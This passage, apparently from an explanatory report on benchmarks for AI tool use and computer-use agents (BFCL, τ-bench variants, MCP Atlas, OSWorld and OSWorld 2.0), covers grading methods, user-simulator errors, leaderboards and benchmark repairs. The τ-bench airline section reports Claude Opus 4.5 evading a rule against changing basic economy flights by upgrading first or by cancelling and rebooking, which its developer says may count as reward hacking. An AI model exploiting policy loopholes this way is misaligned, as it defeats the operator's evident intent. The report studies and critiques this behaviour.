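| Grok 4, prompt | 63.0 | 74.0 | 50.5 | 47.0 | 82.8 | 72.5 | 84.3 |
| Kimi K2, native | 59.1 | 66.5 | 29.0 | 50.6 | 81.6 | 78.7 | 87.3 |
| GPT-5.2, native | 55.9 | 75.5 | 45.8 | 28.1 | 81.9 | 70.4 | 79.4 |
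| Qwen3-235B, prompt | 52.2 | 50.5 | 19.4 | 44.6 | 90.3 | 78.7 | 78.9 |
| Nanbeige4-3B, native | 51.4 | 21.5 | 36.8 | 51.1 | 81.6 | 79.4 | 83.1 |

The non-live scores are all between 81% and 91%, so they barely separate these models, while web search scores range from 21.5% to 82.5%. *Agent-Reflex* (2026) finds the breakdown useful because a model can score near the maximum on single calls and still fail the multi-turn conversations.

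GPT-5.2 scores 28.1% on multi-turn tasks, well below the 51.1% of Nanbeige4-3B, a model with about three billion parameters, and also below the 34.5% of OpenAI's own small GPT-5 nano. These scores don't show that Nanbeige4-3B is generally better at long jobs. The unanswered questions and skipped turns may explain part of GPT-5.2's low score, and some developers train on BFCL's own tasks.

The leaderboard also lacks Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra, which came out after the April update, so readers can't use it to compare the best models of late 2026 at function calling.

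Release 2026.3.23 of BFCL's software appeared on PyPI about three weeks before the leaderboard update. It may have been used for the newest entries, but LLM Reference lists the official results only as "BFCL V4". EvalScope's instructions install an older release, 2025.10.27.1. Published scores should include the exact release as well as the benchmark version.

### Comparing scores across versions

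Overall scores from versions 3 and 4 are not comparable because they are calculated differently. In EvalScope's sample results for Alibaba's Qwen-Plus, based on just ten items per category, the overall score falls from 58.2% on version 3 to 52.1% on version 4, although the multi-turn score rises from 7.5% to 37.5%. The version 3 figure is a plain average of 17 categories, while the version 4 figure gives 40% of the weight to web search and memory, which version 3 didn't include.

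Categories with the same name can contain different items between versions. The older dataset card lists 41 live relevance items, while version 4 has 16. Live multiple items rose from 1,037 to 1,053, and live irrelevance items from 875 to 884. The total number of live items is the same in both, so the maintainers appear to have moved 25 relevance items into the other two categories. The card also lists 200 "composite" conversations that combine missing functions, missing parameters and long context. EvalScope's version 4 list does not include this category.

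Two version 4 scores can also differ for reasons unrelated to the model. LLM Reference lists one result from Sarvam that leaves out three live multiple items, and another from InclusionAI that used Claude Code, a coding agent's harness. What appears to be the same Qwen3-235B model scored 25.6% on memory in the AgenticQwen paper and 19.4% on the official leaderboard. Comparisons are safest when one team has run both models with the same software release, mode and categories.

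## Tool-use tests with simulated users and working servers

In BFCL's multi-turn tests, the user's messages are fixed and the agent has no company rules to follow. Real customers answer questions, leave out details and ask for things the company doesn't allow. Sierra, which builds customer-service agents, released τ-bench in June 2024 to test agents under these conditions. A second language model, the user simulator, plays the customer.

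*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) has two domains, an online shop with 115 tasks and an airline with 50. Each has a database, tools for reading and changing it, and a written policy. The tools enforce some rules, such as returning an error if the agent tries to charge a card that isn't in the customer's profile. Other rules appear only in the policy. For example, the airline's baggage allowance depends on membership and cabin class, and the agent has to work out how many bags to charge for.

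### One customer's return

In one retail task, the simulator plays Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can only make the return or the exchange, she wants whichever saves her more money, but she also wants to know how much each would save. According to the simulator's instructions, she is also in debt, sad and "very brief".

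The agent sees none of this. It starts with the policy and the tools and has to get the rest from Mei and the database. The policy allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so Mei can't have both. The agent has to notice the conflict, find the cheapest bed and chair, and tell her what each option would save. The return saves $54.04 and the exchange $41.64, so Mei should choose the return. The only database change in the answer key is a return of the water bottle, with the refund going to Mei's credit card.

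When the conversation ends, the grader compares the final database with the one this change would produce. It also searches the agent's messages for "54.04" and "41.64". The reward is

$$
r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}}
$$

where each factor is 0 or 1, so the agent has to pass both checks. It can look up as many records as it likes and word its messages in any way. If it exchanges the chair or refunds a different card, it fails.

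This method needs tasks with exactly one right outcome. If Mei's instructions didn't state her preference, she might choose the return in one run and the exchange in the next. Yao and colleagues looked for such gaps by running each retail task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and inspecting the tasks it rarely or never passed.

The grader can still pass an agent that breaks the policy. The shop requires the customer's confirmation before a return, but an agent that skips this step leaves the database in the same state as one that asks.

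At launch, GPT-4o passed about 61% of retail tasks and 35% of airline tasks. Its pass^8 in retail, the chance of passing the same task in all eight attempts, was about 25%.

### Customers who can act

In τ-bench, only the agent can change anything. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) adds a telecom domain in which the simulated customer has a phone with 30 functions of its own. The agent can turn on roaming from the company's side, but only the customer can turn off airplane mode. The agent has to ask the customer to do that and work out from the reply whether it helped.

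Software builds these tasks by combining small faults. For each fault, one function creates the problem (airplane mode on), another fixes it (airplane mode off), and a third checks the result (the phone has service). This produces 2,285 tasks, of which the standard test uses 114. The software also checks that each reference solution works and that the problem remains until the solution's last step.

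Barres and colleagues also tested agents that could operate the phone themselves. When the agents had to guide a customer instead, GPT-4.1's success rate fell by 18 percentage points and o4-mini's by 25. Much of the difficulty therefore came from giving instructions and interpreting the customer's replies.

GPT-4.1 passed only 34% of the telecom tasks in 2025, but later models pass nearly all of them. Anthropic reports 98.2% in its system card for Claude Opus 4.5. In that test, Claude Opus 4.1 simulated the customer, and Anthropic added instructions to both the agent's and the customer's prompts to prevent known failures.

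### Bank documents and bad phone lines

Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, released in March 2026, adds a banking domain whose rules are spread over 698 documents. To handle a disputed payment, an agent may have to find the right procedure, freeze the card, open the dispute and issue a temporary credit, in that order. Some of the tools it needs appear only in the documents. Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026) designed the domain, described in *τ-Knowledge*, because most benchmarks test document search and tool use separately.

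At launch, the best model, GPT-5.2, passed about 25% of the banking tasks. When Sierra gave models the exact documents they needed, the best result was only 40%, so search was not the only obstacle.

The best score has since doubled. Qwen3.8 Max led with 51.3% at the start of December 2026, followed by Grok 4.6 with 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 with 50.5%, in independent runs listed on Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* page. The domain has 97 tasks, so less than one task separates the three. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* page lists this test and the telecom one as legacy evaluations.

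The three older domains leave less room for improvement than banking. In *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026), GPT-5.5 passed 96.5% of telecom tasks, 88.6% of retail, 88.0% of airline and 45.4% of banking, with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the customer.

τ³-Bench also has a voice version, in which the customer may have an accent, interrupt the agent or call from a noisy café. The voice agents Sierra tested passed 31–51% of tasks with clean audio and 26–38% under realistic conditions. Text agents with reasoning reached about 85%. A common failure began with one misheard letter in a name or email address, which left the agent unable to verify the customer.

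### The basic economy loophole

The airline domain's policy forbids changes to basic economy flights. When a customer asks for one, the correct response in the answer key is to refuse. Claude Opus 4.5 often found a way round the rule. Because the policy lets any passenger change cabin and allows flight changes outside basic economy, the model offered to upgrade the customer first and then change the flight. In other conversations it cancelled the booking and made a new one. The grader marked these attempts as failures.

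Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* presents the upgrade as a legitimate solution that the benchmark's designers hadn't anticipated. Each step complied with the written policy, and the customer would pay the fare difference. On this reading, the answer key was wrong. The original τ-bench paper also gives some support to the other route. In its airline example, the agent refuses to change a basic economy flight, then correctly offers to cancel and rebook.

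The system card is more critical. It says the model followed the letter of its instructions but not their spirit, since the airline evidently wanted to stop these customers from changing flights. The model's reasoning suggested that sympathy played a part. It wrote "This is heartbreaking" about a customer who had to rebook after a death in the family. The launch page also acknowledges that in other settings such a workaround could count as reward hacking, or gaming a rule or objective.

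Both readings seem partly right, depending on what happens after the upgrade. A customer who stays in the higher cabin has paid for a ticket that allows changes, and many airlines would welcome the sale. But according to the system card, the process could end with a downgrade to basic economy. If the airline refunded the difference, its restriction on changes would have no effect. The grader scores both versions zero.

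When Anthropic rewrote the policy to rule out every way to change a flight, the model stopped using the loopholes. This suggests it would follow the airline's intent when the policy states that intent explicitly. But a company can't count on foreseeing every loophole, so an agent that looks for them is still a risk.

Anthropic also corrected the airline tasks and grading, and sent the fixes to Sierra. Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 70.1% on the original version to 87.8% on the corrected one, while Sonnet 4.5's rose from 70.0% to 77.4%. The corrections also covered other faults, so the loopholes explain only part of the increase. Anthropic had an interest in the result, but it advised against using the airline section to compare models. τ³-Bench includes several of Anthropic's fixes and others from an audit by Amazon.

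### How simulated customers distort scores

A user simulator can make the test unfairly hard, for example by ending the conversation before the agent has finished. It can also make the test too easy by revealing facts the agent should have asked for.

Barres and colleagues had two people review each conversation in a sample. The reviewers found simulator errors in 47% of airline conversations, 40% of retail and 16% of telecom. Errors serious enough to prevent success occurred in 13%, 12% and 6%, respectively. At those rates, even a perfect agent would fail about one airline conversation in eight. The telecom simulator probably made fewer errors because it could check the state of its simulated phone instead of generating it.

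Jain and Sandhu measured the effect on scores by keeping GPT-5.5 as the agent and changing only the model that played the customer. They tried seven:

| Domain | GPT-5.5's lowest score | GPT-5.5's highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Telecom | 83.3% (Gemma-26B as customer) | 96.5% (Gemini 3.5 Flash) |
| Airline | 64.0% (GPT-5.4 mini) | 92.0% (Qwen3.6-35B) |
| Retail | 58.8% (GPT-5.4 mini) | 88.6% (Gemini 3.5 Flash) |
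| Banking | 41.2% (GPT-4.1 mini) | 45.8% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) |

Each task was run only once per simulator, so some of the variation is chance, especially on the 50 airline tasks. But chance is unlikely to explain a 30-point range over 114 retail tasks, so a τ-bench score is hard to interpret unless the simulator is named.

The score also misses many simulator errors. In 24.4% of the successful conversations, the simulated customer broke at least one of its instructions, most often by giving information too early. One opened a telecom call with "I'm John Smith, by the way. My number is 555-123-2002." Giving information early barely changed the agent's chance of success, presumably because GPT-5.5 would have asked for it anyway. When the customer abandoned or changed its goal, the success rate fell by about 51 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the criteria for these errors and applied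 them, and one author checked only a small sample.

Two studies replaced the simulator with people. In one, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 participants for the 165 original tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. Most general-purpose models playing the customer were easier to serve than people were. They were more polite and gave more detail at once. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of the participants'.

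The participants also disagreed with the grader, rating the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations graded as failures and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those graded as passes. Customers can't see the database, so some participants may have believed a false confirmation.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller average gap but large differences between tasks. The study used 18 retail tasks, chosen so that GPT-4o's success rates with a simulated customer were evenly spread from 0% to 100% and averaged 50%. With human participants in the United States, the average was 45.2%. On the tasks it had always failed with the simulator, GPT-4o succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On those it had passed 60% of the time, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people. Part of the rise from 0% to 30.8% is a selection effect, since a task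 chosen because GPT-4o failed it five times in a row will often look easier on another try.

The agent also succeeded more often with speakers of Standard American English (50.6% of conversations) than with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4%). A benchmark whose simulated users all write in the same style of English can't measure this gap.

Some simulators look more reliable. *AppWorld-UL* (2026), a benchmark in which agents can ask a simulated user for help, reports that reviewers found 4 wrong replies out of 312, or 1.3%. At that rate, ten replies would have about a 12% chance of including at least one error. GPT-5.5 scored 39.2 when GPT-4.1 simulated the user and 44.5 when GPT-5 did.

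Developers can also screen user simulators before they publish a benchmark. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of τ-bench, used GPT-5.6 Sol to review candidate simulators and chose GLM-5.2. GPT-5.6 Sol still found errors that affected the result in 23.9% of GLM-5.2's conversations with one of the agents.

### Working tool servers

τ-bench's tools are Python functions written for the test, so they return tidy results. Other benchmarks connect agents to working software through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for describing tools to a model and passing its calls to them. A program that offers tools in this way is called an MCP server.

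Scale AI's *MCP Atlas* has 1,000 tasks that use 36 real servers and 220 tools, including web search, GitHub, Slack and databases. Each task requires three to six calls and gives the model 10 to 25 tools to choose from. Several of these are plausible distractors, usually from the same servers as the tools it needs. Fixed data in the files and databases keeps the answers stable.

In one task, a user wants the abstract of a 2024 paper on advertising controls, plus the date and locality of the company's most engaging campaign from 2015 to 2023. GLM 4.5 found the paper but looked for the campaign in a store of construction-company data and gave up. GPT-5 searched the company's Notion workspace, found three campaigns tied for first place, and reported all three.

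The grader divides the reference answer into claims, five in this example. A model judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, compares the agent's final answer with each claim and scores the claim 0, 0.5 or 1. The agent passes the task if the average is at least 75%. GLM 4.5 got two claims right and failed with 40%. An answer with four correct claims and one false one would pass with 80%, even if the false claim was the one the user cared about most. The judge doesn't receive the agent's calls, so it can't penalise an agent that damaged a file along the way.

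On average across the models tested, 36% of failures involved no tool call. In another 26% the model stopped after part of the task, and in 14% it chose the right tool but gave it wrong arguments. These averages include very weak models, one of which passed only 0.8% of tasks, so they may not hold for the best agents. Scale AI gave the models no system prompt, which may have made some less likely to use the tools.

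In December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 led Scale AI's leaderboard with 62.3%. By June 2026, CodingFleet's *MCP Atlas Leaderboard*, which collects developers' own results, listed Gemini 3.5 Flash at 83.6% and Claude Fable 5 at 83.3%. Google and Anthropic used different harnesses, so you can't tell from the 0.3-point difference which model is better.

*MCP-Atlas* (2026), the accompanying paper, argues that the work of writing a separate checking script for each task had kept earlier MCP benchmarks below 250 tasks. Toolathlon, which *The Tool Decathlon* (2025) introduced, has only 108 tasks, but each has its own script that inspects the final state of the software. The tasks cover 32 applications and take much longer; Claude Sonnet 4 averaged about 27 rounds of tool calls. Many requests are deliberately vague, as a busy colleague's might be.

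Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best result at launch, 38.6%. According to the paper, all the models tested struggled mainly to use information from long histories and to keep track of tool errors. Both weaknesses matter more in a 27-round task than in a five-round one.

Microsoft's ThinkingBox, a newer test, also runs agents in isolated MCP sessions. It grades both the final records and any side effects, so an agent can fail for changing something it should have left alone (Kundu, 2026, *The Agent Said It Was Done. The Database Disagreed*).

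## How OSWorld runs and grades a desktop task

OSWorld also grades the state an agent leaves behind, but that state is inside ordinary desktop programs that were not built for testing. LibreOffice, a free office suite, has no function that reports whether a spreadsheet matches what the user asked for. OSWorld therefore includes code to prepare each task and to find and check the result.

### One spreadsheet, from file to verdict

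In one task that Epoch AI describes, the agent has to fill every blank cell in a block of a spreadsheet with the value from the cell above. Each task has a configuration file. A simplified version for this one, with invented file names, might look like this:

```
instruction    Fill each blank cell in B1:E30 with the value above it
snapshot       Ubuntu with LibreOffice Calc
setup          download sales.xlsx; open it in Calc
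after the run  bring the Calc window to the front; save the file
result         fetch sales.xlsx from the virtual machine
expected       fetch sales_answer.xlsx from online storage
compare        check that the two tables match
```

The harness first restores the virtual machine from its snapshot, or saved state, then downloads the spreadsheet and opens it. Xie and colleagues chose this method over storing a separate snapshot for every task because each snapshot would have taken up gigabytes. The 369 tasks have 302 different starting states, and many begin partway through a job, with files and windows already open.

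Setup can go wrong before the agent does anything. XLANG Lab describes a task in which the agent must paste a picture at the cursor in a document. The setup code puts the cursor on the ninth line by pressing the down arrow eight times. If the word processor is still loading, the key presses have no effect and the agent starts with the cursor in the wrong place.

Next, the agent receives the instruction and its first observation, usually a screenshot of 1920 by 1080 pixels. The original experiments also used the accessibility tree. A raw tree can contain millions of tokens, the units of text a model reads, so the harness reduces it to a table of each element's type, name, text, position and size. Another option, Set-of-Marks, draws numbered boxes on the screenshot so the model can pick a number instead of estimating coordinates.

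The model replies in Python. For the spreadsheet, it might write:

```
pyautogui.click(85, 190)     # the box showing the current cell
pyautogui.write('B5\n')      # jump to cell B5
pyautogui.write('North\n')   # type the missing value
```

The harness runs the code, takes a new screenshot and prompts the model for the next step. Each reply counts as one step, even if it contains several commands or a loop, so an agent could fill a whole spreadsheet column in one step. The model can reply WAIT if a program is still loading. Xie and colleagues allowed 15 steps. Nearly all the top entries in Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results from 7 August, had a limit of 100.

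After the agent finishes or runs out of steps, the harness carries out the "after the run" line. In this example it saves the file, so an agent that filled in the cells but didn't save would still pass. One "getter" function then fetches the agent's spreadsheet, another fetches the reference copy, and an evaluator function compares them and returns the score.

Other tasks need different getters. To check whether the agent has deleted Amazon's tracking cookies, the getter reads Chrome's cookie data. If the answer changes over time, such as a researcher's citation count, the getter looks up the current value on the web. OSWorld's developers sometimes needed reverse-engineering tools, for example to decrypt account information in the email program Thunderbird. They wrote 134 evaluator functions and spent about two hours per task writing and testing the evaluation.

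### Tasks with no solution

Thirty of the 369 tasks are impossible by design. Some require a feature that the software no longer has, and others require one that never existed but that a real user once asked about. The agent has to recognise this and reply FAIL. If it replies DONE or keeps trying until it runs out of steps, it scores zero.

These tasks test a useful skill, because an assistant that won't say a task is impossible may waste an hour or change the wrong setting. But the grader doesn't check why an agent gave up. An agent that replied FAIL to every task without looking at the screen would score 8.1%, higher than 21 of the 26 combinations of model and input that Xie and colleagues tested in 2024. They noticed that some models, such as Gemini Pro working from screenshots, gave up easily and got undeserved credit this way.

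For today's agents, the opposite habit costs more. One that completed every possible task but never replied FAIL could score only about 92%.

### What the tasks ask for

Nine computer-science students who co-wrote the OSWorld paper spent about 1,800 hours building the tasks. They took ideas from forums, video tutorials and how-to sites, and adapted 84 tasks from earlier benchmarks. Two authors who hadn't written a given task then tried to complete it.

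The tasks use Chrome, Thunderbird, the VLC media player, the VS Code editor, the GIMP image editor, LibreOffice's spreadsheet, document and presentation programs, and basic tools such as the file manager and terminal. Of the 369 tasks, 268 use one application and 101, or 27.4%, use several. OSWorld's developers had to invent many of the multi-application tasks because online tutorials rarely cover more than one program. Most testers leave out the eight Google Drive tasks, which often fail during setup.

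Most tasks are short. In *OSWorld-Human*, Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2025) worked out by hand the steps a person would need for each one. According to Epoch AI, which used their data, the median is six steps, the number needed to colour the background layer of an image that is already open. About 12% of tasks need more than 20 steps and 5% need more than 50. One of the longest, marking a set of multiple-choice exams and entering the results in a spreadsheet, takes 104.

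The average varies by application:

| Application | Average actions | Average after grouping |
|---|---|---|
| GIMP | 4.6 | 3.2 |
| Operating system | 4.9 | 3.8 |
| VS Code | 6.3 | 5.1 |
| VLC | 6.3 | 4.8 |
| Chrome | 6.8 | 5.0 |
| LibreOffice Impress (presentations) | 8.5 | 4.5 |
| LibreOffice Writer (documents) | 9.0 | 6.1 |
| Thunderbird | 9.6 | 8.8 |
| LibreOffice Calc (spreadsheets) | 13.6 | 5.9 |

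The last column counts actions as one step if a person could do them all without looking at the screen again. For example, clicking a cell, typing a formula and filling it down the column would count as one step. Grouping actions this way reduces the step count most in spreadsheets, where the layout barely changes, and least in email.

### Success in fewer steps

OSWorld's ordinary score gives the same credit to an agent that takes six steps and one that takes sixty. Abhyankar and colleagues proposed a stricter measure, the weighted efficiency score. Averaged over $n$ tasks, it is:

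$$
\text{WES}^{+} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} r_t \, \frac{t_{\text{exp}}}{t_{\text{actual}}}
$$

Here $r_t$ is 1 if the agent completed task $t$ and 0 if it failed, $t_{\text{exp}}$ is the number of steps in the human solution, and $t_{\text{actual}}$ is the number the agent took. An agent that completed a six-step task in 15 steps would score 0.4 on it. A companion score, WES⁻, penalises agents that take many steps before failing.

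The best agents of spring 2025 scored much lower under this measure. Agent S2, a framework running Gemini 2.5, fell from 41.4% to 28.2% against single actions and to 17.4% against grouped ones. ByteDance's UI-TARS-1.5 started slightly higher, at 42.5%, but fell further, to 23.7% and 14.3%. The leading agents took 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as they needed.

Steps also get slower as a run goes on. In a timing study of Agent S2 on 37 tasks, late steps could take three times as long as early ones, because the prompt included everything the agent had done so far. Model calls for planning and for checking its own work took 75% to 94% of the time. Double-spacing two paragraphs took an agent 12 minutes, while a typical user would need less than 30 seconds.

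The human solutions are not always the shortest possible. Outside the operating-system tasks, the annotators generally avoided scripts, since most office workers don't write them. An agent that edits a spreadsheet with a few lines of Python could finish in fewer steps than the "expected" number.

### The 72% human baseline

AI companies often compare their OSWorld scores with the human result of 72.36%. AGI, Inc.'s *The World's Most Capable Computer Agent* (2025), for example, put that figure beside its own agent's 76.26%. The original study didn't measure how well competent office workers perform, so the comparison doesn't show that the agent is better than they are.

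The students Xie and colleagues tested had basic software skills but were new to the tasks and the programs. Their median time per task was just under two minutes. They completed 84.9% of the tasks that took less than a minute and 81.1% of those that took one to three minutes, but only 49.6% of the longer ones. They probably spent some of that time finding the right menu, which a daily GIMP user wouldn't need to do.

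The students also lost points because of faults in the benchmark. They took the test in 2024, before the maintainers rewrote many of the instructions and graders, and XLANG Lab still used their original score of 72% when it published new scores in 2025. A developer who says that an agent with 86% has beaten humans is comparing results from different versions of the test.

People can do much better with more preparation. When Abhyankar and colleagues built their step-by-step solutions, two graduate students worked through the tasks, then carried out the steps in the virtual machine and passed every one. They had advantages that no agent should get, including the forum posts behind many tasks and the reference files used for grading. Still, their result shows that most of the 28% that the original students missed was within human ability. A business would want to know how experienced users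 score on the current tasks without those aids, but nobody has published that figure.

### The July 2025 repairs

By mid-2025, AI companies and other users had reported about 300 problems with OSWorld. A team of around ten people spent two months fixing them, and XLANG Lab released the result as OSWorld-Verified on 28 July.

Many of the faults caused the grader to reject correct work. One task asks for double spacing in the first two paragraphs of a document but doesn't say what to do with the empty line between them. The repaired grader accepts either choice. Another task asks the agent to join two CSV files without saying whether to keep both header rows. Other graders had rejected work for using a different shade of green, omitting a dollar sign or getting the right answer with an unexpected spreadsheet formula.

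Some tasks that the OSWorld team considered impossible turned out to be possible. For example, the team believed that VS Code couldn't change its background in the way one task asked, but an agent could do it by installing an extension. To prevent such disputes, the team limited some instructions to a program's built-in features.

The team also replaced broken website checks and moved testing to Amazon's cloud, where up to 50 virtual machines can run at once. A full test now takes less than an hour, down from more than ten. Running tests on the same kind of machine also makes results easier to compare, since an agent may fail on a slow computer because a program hasn't opened yet.

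XLANG Lab found that people who discovered faults had little reason to report them. Some testers kept their own versions of the benchmark, and some changed tasks to get higher scores. To appear on the verified leaderboard, developers must now let the maintainers run their agent, although trusted institutions can submit their own records instead.

These repairs made the test fairer, but new scores can't be compared directly with earlier ones. XLANG Lab says it mainly changed the graders and edited instructions only when necessary, but Epoch AI reports that the July update affected most of the instructions and that the maintainers have changed about another 10% since then. Epoch AI also judged that about a tenth of the tasks still had serious errors, so further repairs could raise scores again even if the agents don't improve.

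A few agents have scores from both before and after the update. The older ones below come from Abhyankar and colleagues and the newer ones from Yutori:

| Agent and step limit | Original OSWorld | OSWorld-Verified | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 100 steps | 28% | 35.6% | +7.6 |
| Agent S2 with Gemini 2.5, 50 steps | 41.4% | 45.8% | +4.4 |
| UI-TARS-72B-DPO, 50 steps | 24.6% | 25.8% | +1.2 |
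| UI-TARS-1.5-7B, 100 steps | 26.9% | 27.4% | +0.5 |

The repairs may not explain all of these gains, because the harness code changed too, and the smallest gain is well within the normal variation between runs. The update seems to have added at most a few points for agents of that period, far too few to explain the later rise above 80%. Stronger agents may benefit more, since a repaired grader raises a score only if the agent can do the task.

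### Scores from 2024 to 2026

In the original paper, GPT-4 with an accessibility tree scored highest, at 12.24%. With screenshots alone, the input the leading models now use, the best score was 5.8%. In a sample of 550 failed attempts, more than three-quarters included inaccurate mouse clicks, often when the model had a sensible plan.

By February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet led with 28%. The table below uses Yutori's copy of the verified leaderboard to show results from then on. It separates bare models, which work from screenshots and have no dedicated way to run code, from agent systems, most of which can run code.

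| Best result by | Bare model | Score | Agent system | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early August 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 43.9% | CoACT-1 | 60.8% |
| End of October 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.9% | Agent S3 with GPT-5 | 69.9% |
| End of December 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.9% | Agent S3 with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 | 72.6% |
| Mid-March 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.1% | HIPPO Agent with Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% |
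| End of April 2026 | Holo3-35B-A3B | 80.4% | OpenAPA with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.3% |
| End of May 2026 | Holo3-35B-A3B | 80.4% | Pointer Agent with Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.6% |
| Early August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% | Intelligence-Indeed Agent | 90.2% |

In August 2025, the best agent system led the best bare model by 17 points, and a year later by about four. Between those dates, H Company's Holo3 briefly ranked first. It is a bare model with about 35 billion parameters, trained specifically for computer use.

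Newer models seem to need less outside help with planning and clicking, but a good framework can still greatly improve a weaker model's score. *StateAct* reports that a 31-billion-parameter model rose from 66.9% to 81.1% on OSWorld-Verified with a framework that gives agents information about a program's state as well as its screen. Someone choosing a model should therefore look at scores achieved without a framework, while someone buying a finished agent should look at the score for the whole system.

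The leaderboard covers only the agents that developers submitted. For example, OpenAI's bare entries all date from July 2025, so the leaderboard has no bare result for GPT-5.5.

The newest bare-model result, from 3 August 2026, is 86.1%, apparently for Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max. It is listed in an October update to the tracker Steel.dev but not on Yutori's copy of the verified board, and its lead over Claude Fable 5 is less than one task out of 361. According to Steel.dev, Anthropic has replaced its earlier score of 79.6% for Claude Mythos Preview with an average of five runs on a revised harness.

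Yutori's copy predates GPT-6 Astra, and developers have started to report scores on OSWorld 2.0, which came out on 26 June 2026.

### Grading the work in between

Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA built OSWorld-Pro to find out how far agents get before they fail. Its 305 tasks are new and have about nine subgoals each. One task, which runs on a version of Linux that OSWorld doesn't use, is to prepare a quarterly business review. The agent has to create a workbook with formulas and a chart, a written report that includes some of the workbook's figures, and a presentation that uses the chart. The task has 13 subgoals, and later ones depend on earlier ones.

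People reviewed sample runs step by step and recorded which subgoal each step was aimed at, whether that subgoal was possible, and whether the step advanced or completed it. This took more than 5,000 hours. The researchers then used these records to test model judges. The best judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, matched the human verdict 94.1% of the time on whether the agent had completed a subgoal, close to the 95.6% for a second person. It was much worse at recognising when a subgoal was impossible.

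GPT-5.6 Sol then graded new runs from 14 models. An agent passed a task if it completed every subgoal that the human annotators considered possible. Claude Opus 5 passed 75.7% of the tasks, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld. It would be natural to conclude that final-state checks had let about eight points' worth of bad work through, but the comparison can't show that because too much else changed:

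| | OSWorld | OSWorld-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 361 or 369 | 305 different ones |
| Average applications per task | 1.34 | 3.45 |
| Systems | One version of Ubuntu | 19 Linux distributions |
| Step limit | 100 | 250 |
| Grader | Scripts that inspect the final state | A model that reads the whole run |

The harder tasks could explain the whole gap. They almost certainly explain most of the drop for MiniMax M3, an open model that scored 75.2% on OSWorld but 28.9% on OSWorld-Pro, where it often clicked in the wrong place. To measure the effect of the grading method, researchers would have to apply both methods to the same runs. The model judge could also miss errors that a script would catch, because it sees screenshots and doesn't open the finished files.

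The subgoals are more useful for comparing models on the same tasks:

| Model | Tasks passed | Possible subgoals completed | Steps per completed subgoal | Steps spent on an impossible subgoal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 77.7% | 86.7% | 6.7 | 12.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 76.4% | 89.2% | 9.9 | 39.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 85.6% | 7.2 | 9.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74.8% | 93.1% | 4.9 | 17.8 |

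Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol failed about the same share of tasks, so a pass-or-fail score would make them look almost identical, but Opus 5 missed twice as many subgoals. When Opus 5 failed, it probably tended to get stuck earlier and leave more of the job undone. A user could often finish GPT-5.6 Sol's failed attempts with less work, although GPT-5.6 Sol was also the judge.

Some successful runs had problems too. In one, Claude Opus 5 completed every subgoal but at one point spent 59 steps on actions unrelated to the task. A final-state check would have given that run a full score.

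## OSWorld 2.0: hour-long workflows and partial credit

In June 2026, when the best agents were completing more than 80% of OSWorld's tasks, XLANG Lab released a much harder successor, *OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan, Zhou et al., 2026). Its 108 jobs would take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, roughly 48 times as long as the original tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 tool calls per job, compared with about 30 for leading agents on the first benchmark.

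The tasks include applying for a visa, editing a video to match a reference, and rebuilding a metal bracket in a design program from an engineering drawing. Nearly two-thirds require at least two applications or websites. The benchmark is meant to represent professional work, but about 90% of the tasks came from trained annotators, who learned the software from tutorials and manuals, then built the files and wrote the graders themselves. The team interviewed some professionals but found this too expensive to do at scale.

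### Websites the testers control

OSWorld 2.0 runs its own versions of 31 websites so that redesigns of the real sites don't break its tasks. MailHub stands in for Gmail, VaultBank for Chase, and ExpenseFlow for Oracle's expense system. The new names keep an agent from going to the real Gmail after it closes a tab. Before each attempt, the harness loads the inbox and account contents. Afterwards, the grader reads the final state of each site and any files the agent uploaded. Agents can still search the open web.

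Because the testers run the sites, they can also change things while the agent works. In one task, an accountant asks the agent to fill in a purchase-order form according to rules that a manager has posted in a team chat. During the run, the manager makes an exception for a camera, then raises the hardware limit from $1,000 to $2,000 and changes the approved supplier. An agent that doesn't check the chat again will fill in the form incorrectly.

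If the files don't contain an answer, the agent can ask a simulated user, which has a limited set of facts about the task. In a visa application, for example, the student's bank certificate shows $12,000 but the programme costs $18,000. Claude Opus 4.7 noticed the shortfall and asked for a new certificate before submitting the application, while weaker agents submitted it without one.

These features make the benchmark more realistic, but they affect few tasks. New information arrives during the run in 10 of the 108 tasks, and only 6 test whether the agent knows when to ask the user. Far more tasks, 46, require the agent to reconcile facts from several sources.

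### An expense claim in 493 steps

In the benchmark's main example, the user has attended the NeurIPS conference and given a talk at Stanford, and wants to claim back the registration fee, flights and hotels. The user instructs the agent to follow the reimbursement guide, look for receipts in the inbox, and take personal details from an earlier claim. The instruction doesn't include the amounts, the account codes or the user's employee number.

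One run went like this:

| Step | Where | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
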